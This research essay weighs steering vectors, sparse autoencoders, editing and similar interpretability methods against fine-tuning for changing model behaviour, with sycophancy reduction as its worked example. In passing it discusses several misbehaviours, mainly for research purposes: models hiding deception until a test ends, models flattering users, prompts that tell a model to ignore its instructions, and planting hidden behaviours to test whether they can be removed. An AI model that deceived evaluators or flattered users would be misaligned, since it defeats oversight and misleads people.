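# Will Control of AI Models Through Their Internals Become Competitive With Training?

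## The two families of methods and what "competitive" means

Interpretability-based control means changing an AI model's behaviour by acting on internal representations or components that someone has identified. A researcher first finds where and how the model represents something, such as flattery or a particular fact, and then changes that representation. The alternative is training, which developers use to shape almost all the behaviour of today's language models. In training, a developer supplies examples, preferences or rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output) until the outputs fit. Nobody has to know what any of the weights represents. Interpretability-based control is separate from "AI control", which is research on containing models that their developers do not trust.

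Developers have a practical reason to want the second approach to work. Training relies on judging a model's outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures of this kind are not robust to failures such as deception, where the outputs look fine. They also warn that correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

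### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can take up the fact that "river" stands nearby. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately and, among other things, retrieves facts. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

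h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers in it, like all the numbers a model computes while processing text, are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token and starts again.

The weights stay the same between requests, while the activations are computed anew for each one. Someone who wants different behaviour can change the input text, the weights, or the activations during processing. Activations are a convenient target because each layer reads from the running sum. A vector added to that sum at layer 22 reaches all later layers just as if layer 22 had produced it.

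### Steering and its relatives

The basic operation on activations is steering:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation at some layer, w is the steering vector, a direction that represents a concept, and the coefficient α sets how strongly to push h in that direction. A negative α pushes away from the concept. The operation relies on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts, at least approximately, as directions in activation space.

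There are several ways to get w. The simplest is a difference of means, which averages the model's activations on angry texts and on calm texts, then subtracts one average from the other. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations, and use its weights as w. However, an accurate probe does not always steer well. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports accurate probes on MLP outputs whose vectors often failed to change behaviour.

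A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a separate network trained to represent activations using only a few of many thousands of features, where a feature is a direction taken to stand for one concept. People or another language model then label the features, and w is the feature whose label matches the desired concept. The last option is gradient descent, the standard algorithm of machine learning, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a set of numbers to reduce the error. It can learn w directly from examples of the desired output. Barez and colleagues note that this is more flexible than a difference of means but generally needs much more computation.

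Wherever w comes from, α has to be tuned. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tune it separately for each method and model, because a value that is too small has no effect and one that is too large damages the text.

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but other kinds of interpretability-based control do. Model editing is a targeted change to the weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest as it was. Unlearning means removing specified knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Researchers attempt it both by ordinary training and by acting on components they have located in the model.

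### Training and prompting

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a finished model on examples of good answers, using gradient descent to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, people (or a reward model trained on people's choices) rate them, and the algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

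Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a full update changes about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 8 (the shorter dimension of B and A) trains 65,536.

Prompting, or directing the model through instructions in its input, belongs to neither family and competes with both. Atticus Geiger, an interpretability researcher, complained in a talk that people who study steering are often not eager to compare it with the strong baselines. To make a model angry, for example, one can fine-tune it on angry text or simply ask it to be angry. *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* (Geiger 2024) leaves open how much work it will take before either of those stops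 being the right way to get a desired behaviour.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a company wants its model to flatter users less. The flattery comes partly from training. Human raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so the reward ends up favouring agreement.

The company first has to decide what to measure. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean both going along with a user's claims and protecting the user's self-image. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that how often a model does one does not predict how often it does the other. In that study, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate of protecting users' self-image, although earlier work on agreement had ranked it among the worst. The three studies below all measure agreement, which is easy to score but only part of what the company wants.

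**Prompting** needs no training data and no access beyond the ability to send text, but simply telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) put contested yes-or-no questions to six models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, with a remark from the user leaning one way or the other. The simple instruction helped some models moderately and made Llama 4 Scout worse. A longer prompt worked far better. It contained ten worked examples, each reasoning through what the answer would be if the user had leaned the opposite way. When the user sounded certain, Claude Opus's sycophancy score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. The scale is logarithmic, so 1.40 means that the model was about 25 times as likely to say yes when the user leaned towards yes. But with the longer prompt, the model has to read ten examples and write out its reasoning on every request,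 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, did so even more.

**LoRA** needs training examples and either the model's weights or a provider that sells fine-tuning. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, worked with SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. They wrote true-or-false questions with ChatGPT's help, paired each with a user's opinion, and counted how often the opinion flipped the model's answer. One method they tested, from *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), teaches the model to give the same correct answer whatever the user thinks. With 800 training questions, it cut flips by 23 percentage points, to 1%. The training took about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, or roughly a minute on one current data-centre chip. Larger models need more hardware, but still a modest amount.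 *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used two such chips for most of its LoRA runs and three for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Reinforcement learning on the same questions reduced flips from 23% to 4%, using a method from Mytsyk and colleagues that needs no correct answers. It took about 80 times as much computation as the supervised recipe because the model writes 64 answers to a single question at every training step.

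**A steering vector** also needs examples, but only to find a direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer, and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer at a single middle layer of Gemma 2 27B and of Qwen 3 32B. This requires running the texts through the model and averaging, without changing any weights. They then tried a range of coefficients on separate questions and chose −2,000 for Gemma and −200 for Qwen, whose activations are smaller. On Gemma, the vector lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 8.9 percentage points, from 59.7%. At the strongest setting on Qwen, some vectors broke the model, which kept repeating "the truth that is the truth". Labelled examples may not even be necessary, since ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic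 and Judge, which other researchers had extracted for general use, achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen.

Access is the tightest constraint on steering. Steering requires changing a model's activations while it runs. The developer and anyone who hosts an open model can do this, but a customer who can only send text to a closed model cannot.

These numbers do not rank the methods, since the studies used different models, questions and measures. They do show that training can already take as little as a minute of computation and 800 questions, which leaves little room for a rival method to win by using less compute and data alone.

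### Where one family ends and the other begins

Kelkar and colleagues' vector clearly belongs with interpretability-based control, and LoRA with training. A steering vector learned by gradient descent is harder to classify because it acts on activations, but training fits it to outputs and nobody has to work out what it represents.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes all the methods as one equation, so the mathematics does not support dividing them into those that change activations and those that change weights. A layer component computes Wh + b, where b is a stored constant called the bias. Full fine-tuning changes W and b, LoRA changes W, and a steering vector has exactly the effect of changing b. But LoRA's contribution, BAh, depends on the input, whereas a fixed vector adds the same thing to every token it is applied to. In the 4,096-wide example above, the steering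 vector has 4,096 numbers and LoRA has 65,536.

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) removes even that difference. It freezes the weights and uses gradient descent to learn an intervention on activations, made up of a vector plus a small input-dependent map, much like a LoRA applied to the residual stream. Researchers disagree on how to classify it. Geiger, who worked on ReFT, places it between cheap fine-tuning and steering. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) groups it with LoRA as fine-tuning. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, count it as activation steering, though they note that it minimises a standard fine-tuning loss.

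Placing the methods on a scale is more useful than dividing them into two groups. The scale below runs from methods that rely mostly on identification to methods that don't rely on it at all.

| Method | Source of the change | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a labelled SAE feature | A researcher picks the feature by its label | Activations |
| Difference of means or probe direction | Labelled examples of a named concept | Activations |
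| Fine-tuning only selected attention heads | Analysis picks the heads, gradient descent the change | Weights |
| Steering vector learned by gradient descent | Fit to desired outputs | Activations |
| ReFT | Fit to desired outputs | Activations |
| LoRA, full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Fit to desired outputs or rewards | Weights |

Even at the top of the scale, a method can steer a model without reverse engineering it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. A difference of means skips these steps. It starts from a human concept and takes whatever direction separates the examples. Even if adding a vector changes the model's behavior as intended, that doesn't prove the vector's direction was the right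 one. When Kelkar and colleagues added random vectors of the same size to Qwen, those also reduced sycophancy on average, and the purpose-built vector's effect differed from theirs by less than two standard deviations. On Gemma, the random vectors did almost nothing.

Some methods do not fit on the scale because they use one family to assist the other. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tunes a model, subtracts the original model's activations from the new ones, and uses the difference as a steering vector. *First-Order Steering* (2026) also converts a trained weight change into a vector. Preventative steering instead uses a vector to shape training. It adds the vector during fine-tuning so that the weights do not have to shift in that direction to fit the data, and the finished model runs without it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026)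 does this with a sycophancy vector on Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The forecast depends heavily on which methods on this scale count as interpretability-based control. Adila and colleagues trained interventions on the residual stream that came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while learning only 0.04% as many parameters as the model has. If every method that acts on activations counts, control through internals has nearly matched training on those tasks. If the method must rest on something that a person identified, the same result is a success for training, which can work with far fewer parameters when it is applied to activations. The second reading fits the definition better, since "identified" is the key word in it. Learned vectors and ReFT are then hybrids, and a forecaster who counts them as wins for interpretability should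 say so.

### Four tests

An intervention is competitive if, on tasks and models that matter in practice, its effect on the target is robust and matches that of well-tuned fine-tuning, and its side effects and total cost are no greater. It must also beat prompting, because a method that works less well than a well-written instruction is of little use even if it matches fine-tuning.

*Effect* has to appear in the text that users read. Many studies measure how much steering shifts the model's preference between two answer letters, which is precise but can miss what happens in a full reply. On one opinion question in Kelkar and colleagues' study, steering turned a flattering reply into a disagreeing one but didn't change the model's choice between the two letters.

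*Side effects* are unwanted changes in fluency, ability or safety. They grow with the strength of the intervention. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Xu and colleagues found that models were best at producing coherent, on-task text near zero intervention and got worse in either direction, whether the intervention used weight updates, LoRA or vectors. An evaluation that measures only fluency and the target behavior can miss other side effects. For example, a model that flatters less may simply have become stubborn. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to hold its ground under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, it gave in 33 points less often, but its rate of correcting a wrong answer when shown real evidence fell by about 50 points.

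*Total cost* covers data, computation, staff time and the extra expense of every request while the model is in service. Methods differ in when these costs fall. A long prompt takes almost no work to write but adds computation to every request, whereas a LoRA has to be trained first but can then be merged into the weights, so that it adds no computation per request. For interpretability, the largest cost may be staff time. Barez and colleagues list researcher time, experimental complexity and slow iteration, along with computation, as costs of detailed analysis.

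*Robustness* means that the effect survives new wording, new subjects and deliberate attempts to undo it. Mytsyk and colleagues tested a method that fine-tunes only the 32 attention heads that an analysis had identified as responsible for sycophancy. It was among the best methods under the prompt it was trained on. Under a different prompt, its accuracy when the user gave no opinion dropped by 15 percentage points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data improved under both prompts. The relearning test is a robustness test for unlearning that checks whether brief further training brings back the supposedly removed knowledge.

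To replace training, methods that act on internals would have to pass these tests across most of what developers now use training for. That includes teaching skills a model lacks, where there may be no existing representation to find and adjust. To fill a niche, they only have to be the better choice for one kind of job. Geiger said in 2024 that nobody had yet established such a setting for steering, but suggested a possibility: a developer with a thousand instructions to fit into a prompt could move some of them into steering vectors, leaving the model more room to reason.

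## The case that training will keep its lead

Sceptics expect control through internals to fail these tests on most of what developers now use training for. Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training optimises the wanted behaviour, while interpretability optimises a description of the model and hopes that control will follow.
2. Many concepts are too spread out, or depend too much on context, for a few directions to capture.
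3. Better models follow instructions better, so prompting gets harder to beat.
4. Laboratories already own the data, tools and staff for training.

The best-known sceptics disagree about steering. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie goes furthest in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), writing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, it is "probably better to do it without it". Segerie also doubted that steering vectors add much to prompting, but later called that part of the post overconfident.

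Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a narrower criticism, aimed at reverse engineering. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from near-complete reverse engineering in 2025, he called the outcome foreseeable. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) criticizes the attempt to explain a model from its neurons and circuits upwards, but recommends representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them. Difference-of-means steering works this way, so Hendrycks is fairly optimistic about steering despite his pessimism about reverse engineering.

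Geiger's complaint about missing baselines is even narrower. He is enthusiastic about interpretability as a science, but wants researchers to set their criteria for success before they run an experiment.

### Training aims at the behaviour itself

Fine-tuning corrects the model's output directly, while a difference of means is calculated without accounting for how adding it to the model's activations will change what the model does.

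Geiger expects that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features will never be used in critical systems. He argues that anyone who can state what a feature needs to do has, in effect, the data to train a better one directly.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measured how much the activations at one layer normally differ between two prompts that lead to different answers, in one Qwen and one Llama model. Copying one prompt's activation into the other at that layer alone had little effect on the answer, and so did adding a steering vector the same size as the natural difference. The vectors that worked were 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of copying the activations at every layer. Control in these two models therefore required pushing the activations far outside their normal range, and the way to find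 the right push is to watch the model's behaviour.

Sceptics also cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a hard reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have so far lost. Even the soft reading seems to count against a method in which people pick features by their labels.

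Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that interpretability need not build human knowledge into models. His example is positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents where each token stands in the text. Researchers studied what models had learned, saw the limits of the early scheme and designed better ones, which helped make today's long inputs possible. Goodfire, an interpretability company, likewise wants to guide training by understanding what a model is learning. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to interpret other models. These are good answers to the charge that history dooms interpretability, but they do not help it rival training, because each approach still relies on optimisation for its results.

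The sceptics' claim is strongest for faults that are visible in a model's output. Potts, who works on interpretability, gives the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. People noticed it in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it with better post-training and a new system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the sycophancy to particular weights or activations.

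Deception, by contrast, may not show in the text, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. In these cases, training has no error to correct. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of behaviour today, but expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise, and would invest in interpretability to prepare for that.

Segerie thinks easier methods work even here. He writes that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a model, it would more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone. He also quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a model may not plan to deceive until it has an opportunity, so its activations before then may show no sign of deception. If prompting can bring out the deception, it also produces examples to train on, so the exception to the sceptics' claim covers fewer cases.

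Like training, a steering vector needs labelled examples, but they can come from an easier setting, such as one where the model is told to give false answers. The vector might then also work in cases that nobody can label, depending on how stable such vectors are across settings.

### Concepts may not fit into a few directions

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare language models to the weather. Meteorologists don't track every molecule, because a system with countless weak interactions has properties that its parts do not reveal. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph. A summary also leaves out unusual cases, where the risks often lie. They suggest that sparse autoencoders have disappointed because some concepts may be "distributed too widely across the network", or because the model may not work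 with human concepts at all. They also cite DeepMind's study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found components involved in one task, but these explained the model's behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

An older post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, goes further and argues that the only reliable way to learn what such a system will do may be to run it. One reader replied that coarse predictions would still be possible. Nobody can foresee every move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

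Control may likewise need only a coarse understanding of a model's internals. It may be possible to make a model less flattering on average without fully understanding how it flatters. But the direction for flattery must mean the same thing in different contexts, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B by training a probe on yes-or-no questions. In some training examples, the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for false answers, so the probe had to track the facts rather than the expected reply. The researchers then replayed conversations to the model, including one in which an AI discussed its own consciousness and another in which an AI moved from describing chakras to calling itself a god. Answers to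 basic science questions kept their positions along the direction, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic flipped, so the probe now classified the false ones as factual. The researchers also found that the same steering intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version changed little. Most comparisons of steering with training have used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so they may understate the problem. But Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, most of them role-play, and a story that was clearly fiction had much less effect. Conversations like these can also change a model's answers, so training is vulnerable too.

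Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied context on a smaller scale, in 23 models of 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that stressed, for example, the feelings the word evokes or a typical situation, and recorded how each word's vector moved. The main direction of variation explained only 7% to 15% of the variance, but the movements typically lay about 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, whereas random ones would lie about 90 degrees away. A single vector is therefore a rough fit. Hu and colleagues call single-vector steering a useful approximation that discards meaningful structure, though they did not test steering itself.

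Better steering methods can recover some of that structure. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a prompt that asked for sycophancy. In Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally at every token. They replaced the fixed push with one that depends on the activation:

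h′ = h + α · λ(h) · w

Here λ(h) is a small learned function that reads the activation at each token and sets the strength of the push there. This method was trained to imitate successful prompts, and it beat earlier steering methods. It also compared well with prompting on two of three benchmarks, but prompting did better on the third, which tests explicit instructions.

How well steering works also depends on how broad the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that well-calibrated steering of Qwen 2.5 7B could beat prompting on broad targets, such as a general personality trait, but that the gains were smaller and less consistent on more specific ones. So the sceptics' claim looks right for precise requests and long conversations, but too strong for broad traits. The best remedy so far, a steering push that varies with context, also came from gradient descent,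 which supports the sceptics' point about optimisation.

### Better models make prompting harder to beat

Larger models tend to learn more from their input. A prompt that only partly works on a small model may be enough for a large one, so a steering method that beats prompting on a 2-billion-parameter model could do worse than prompting on the larger models that people use. But steering can also improve with scale, so prompting would overtake it only if prompting improves more.

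In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each vector to make the steered response more likely when added to the model's activations, and to restore the ordinary response when its direction is removed from them. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards given concepts, this method substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it.

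Steering can also work together with a prompt. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that strengthens a model's response to its instructions and filters out implausible output. It raised the average score by 6.5% over the prompt alone, and helped models from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Rewording the prompt was less reliable, since one special prompt helped Llama 3.1 8B but did badly on Qwen models. However, this kind of steering corrects a weakness in following instructions, and if the sceptics are right, larger models will have less of that weakness.

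Prompts are more vulnerable to attack, since a model that follows its developer's instructions may also follow a user who tells it to ignore them. When Wu and colleagues used their method to suppress a concept, the suppression withstood attacks that defeated prompts. This is an advantage over prompting but little evidence of one over training, because the researchers also used the same objective to train LoRA adapters.

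If a sentence of instruction is enough to produce a behaviour, developers need neither steering nor fine-tuning for it. A rising baseline therefore favours training mainly indirectly, because training teaches models to follow instructions.

### Laboratories are set up for training

Training has the advantage of a clear score. *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) lists criticisms of interpretability, not all of which Woodside and Hendrycks share. One is that progress in machine learning depends on metrics, and interpretability has none. Another is that several tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency, had produced nothing solid. Some interpretability researchers partly agree. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) argues that the field lacks criteria for evaluating its work more than it lacks new methods.

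Defenders say that this standard is unfair to a young science. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to Segerie's post on the grounds that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine in advance. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers do the extra work that internals require and then have their methods compared with ones that avoid it. Both arguments support funding research whose use is still unclear, but they don't make a method more competitive, because a developer who chose it would still have to do the extra work.

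An established lead can also disappear quickly. Potts recalls that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the centre of the field almost overnight in 2022, and that people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end.

Simple steering is easy for a laboratory to try, as Kelkar and colleagues showed with their sycophancy vector. Habit and sunk investment may explain why laboratories are slow to adopt elaborate interpretability tools, but they don't explain well why laboratories prefer training to such an easy method. That preference suggests that training works better for most jobs.

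### What would prove the sceptics wrong

Three of the four claims are empirical. The claim about optimisation is partly a matter of definition, because it depends on whether hybrid methods count as training or as control through internals. A fair test needs steering vectors with nothing fitted to outputs except the coefficient.

| Sceptics' claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Optimising the behaviour directly works better | Vectors from labelled activations match well-tuned fine-tuning on behaviours with plentiful training data, at no greater cost or side effects |
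| Concepts don't fit into a few directions | A few fixed vectors keep their effects across subjects and long conversations in large models, including on precise requests |
| Prompting gets harder to beat | Within one model family, steering gains on well-written prompts as the models grow |
| Laboratories' investment in training protects its lead | Several laboratories replace training steps for released models with interventions on internals |

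When a model's outputs do not reveal a fault, fine-tuning has no reliable examples to fit, so a comparison with it proves little. A better test is to plant a hidden behaviour in a model and give two teams the same time and budget to remove it, with one team limited to prompts and training and the other also allowed to use the model's internals. If the first team does as well as the second across many such models, the main exception to the sceptics' argument no longer holds.

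## The case that control through internals will catch up

Optimists argue that developers can choose a model's training examples but not everything it learns from them, whereas someone who has found the mechanism behind a behaviour can change that mechanism alone. They add that changes to internals need little data and are easy to undo. They also argue that few people have worked on these methods so far, and that AI systems can now do much of the labour that held the field back.

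The best-known statement of this case is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Two essays from Goodfire also argue for it, Eric Ho's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) and Thomas McGrath's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Fazl Barez of Oxford set out the most detailed plan in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026). Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it profits if customers accept the argument. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would also try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

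### Changing one mechanism alone

Amodei repeats a remark by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI models are grown more than they are built. Developers set the conditions for growth, but the resulting structure is hard to predict. Only by trying a prompt can they discover that it is a jailbreak, meaning that it tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Amodei thinks a clear view of the internals might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically.

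Ho compares fixing a model with debugging software, where an error message can point a programmer to the fault. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it on different data and hopes that this fixes the problem. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, its expert testers said the model felt "off", but they had no tool for tracing that impression to a cause.

McGrath shows how such a tool might work. Suppose a developer trains a model on maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To see both lessons before the model absorbs them, McGrath scores each SAE feature f against the gradient, the vector that gradient descent uses to work out its adjustments:

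score(f) = average over tokens of [activation of f × (direction of f · gradient)]

The dot product measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction. The features with large dot products are the concepts that training on the example would change. In McGrath's demonstration, they included encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So", which have nothing to do with maths. A developer could then keep the changes related to maths and reject the others.

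McGrath admits that a developer could solve the pirate problem by generating maths solutions in plain English. The method would matter more for lessons that nobody anticipates, such as emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model misbehave widely. There is also some practical evidence. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the wider gains in ability. But a developer who knows which examples caused the behaviour can also use that knowledge to improve training.

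The premise is weakest at the word "alone". In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. If a direction corresponded to one mechanism, increasing the strength would produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have these effects, so they show that such directions exist, but not that directions taken from labelled examples usually behave this way.

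Single neurons seem to mix concepts less often. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, a neuron can contribute the same concept to unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Using that neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of the tool could also weaken its knowledge of the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

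Barez describes a similar danger in medicine. A component that responds to "patient aged 72" might detect age, or it might detect risk factors more generally. If it detects risk factors, suppressing it to remove an age bias could damage the model's legitimate judgement of risk. Even if it does detect age, the model may start relying on date of birth after the edit. Barez therefore wants to test every edit on varied new cases and on general benchmarks. These precautions are sensible, but they mostly test outputs, so someone who makes a supposedly precise edit still faces some of the uncertainty that optimists criticize in training.

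### Little data and an off switch

A provider can add a steering vector for one request and leave it out of the next. In 2024, Anthropic created Golden Gate Claude by amplifying a single feature in one of its models, without having to write training examples about bridges. The resulting model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge even in unrelated conversations.

Newer work reduces the need for data further. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, and this vector can serve as a ready-made steering vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without labelled examples or additional training. In open-weight models, the chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained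 methods, although they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap present neurons as an alternative to SAEs, probes and ordinary steering vectors, so it is still unclear how neurons compare with well-tuned fine-tuning.

LoRA weakens this premise considerably. A provider can keep a LoRA's small matrices separate from the model's weights, load them for one customer and remove them for the next, or scale them up and down. Prompts already vary by user and by request. A steering vector is even smaller than a LoRA, but the difference matters only to a provider who stores a great many of them. Fine-tuning doesn't always need much data either, since 800 questions were enough to nearly eliminate one kind of sycophancy in SmolLM3-3B. Steering's advantage in data is clearest when a developer can name a concept but cannot collect good examples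 of the behaviour.

Optimists also disagree about whether corrections to a model should be possible to switch off. In Barez's plan, a doctor who notices that hair colour is affecting a model's advice on surgery asks for a correction, and the system changes the weights for all future patients. Barez considers temporary changes too easy to override but acknowledges that permanent ones can compound. A hospital that regretted its twentieth correction could not simply switch it off.

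### Easy gains in a young field

In 2025, Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked full-time on interpretability. Amodei pointed out that many parts of the field do not need huge computational resources, so academics and independent researchers can contribute. A group this small may have missed things that take little compute to find.

The recent return to neurons is the best example. In 2023, an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model rated how understandable its neurons were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field turned to SAEs, which require training a second network before anyone can study the first. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this was largely a mistake.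 He retrained an early image model with later improvements to its architecture, leaving its size and training data unchanged. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these sides have one main function.

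In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then studied another Qwen model, which has 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers, the parts of the network that it uses selectively, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. If a few strong activations that people can describe account for most of the model's computation, researchers have spent years building substitutes for neurons that were already usable.

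Other researchers are less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of their replies to Cammarata. Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and accepts that combinations of neurons may matter. The November studies add measurements that the critics had not seen in October, but the models studied have public weights. A LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to models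 with non-public architectures.

The claim that the field is lightly funded is also becoming outdated. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. If easy gains remain, a field with this much money behind it should find them soon, and past neglect will no longer explain weak results. Ho expects interpretability to advance rapidly, as computer vision, language processing and generative modelling did. Those fields advanced largely because researchers scaled up training, so the precedent supports training at least as well as it supports control through internals.

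### AI systems as the missing workforce

Interpretability has long needed more painstaking work than people could do. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei writes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic used another AI model to label the 30 million features, which would take a person about 250 working years at one feature a minute.

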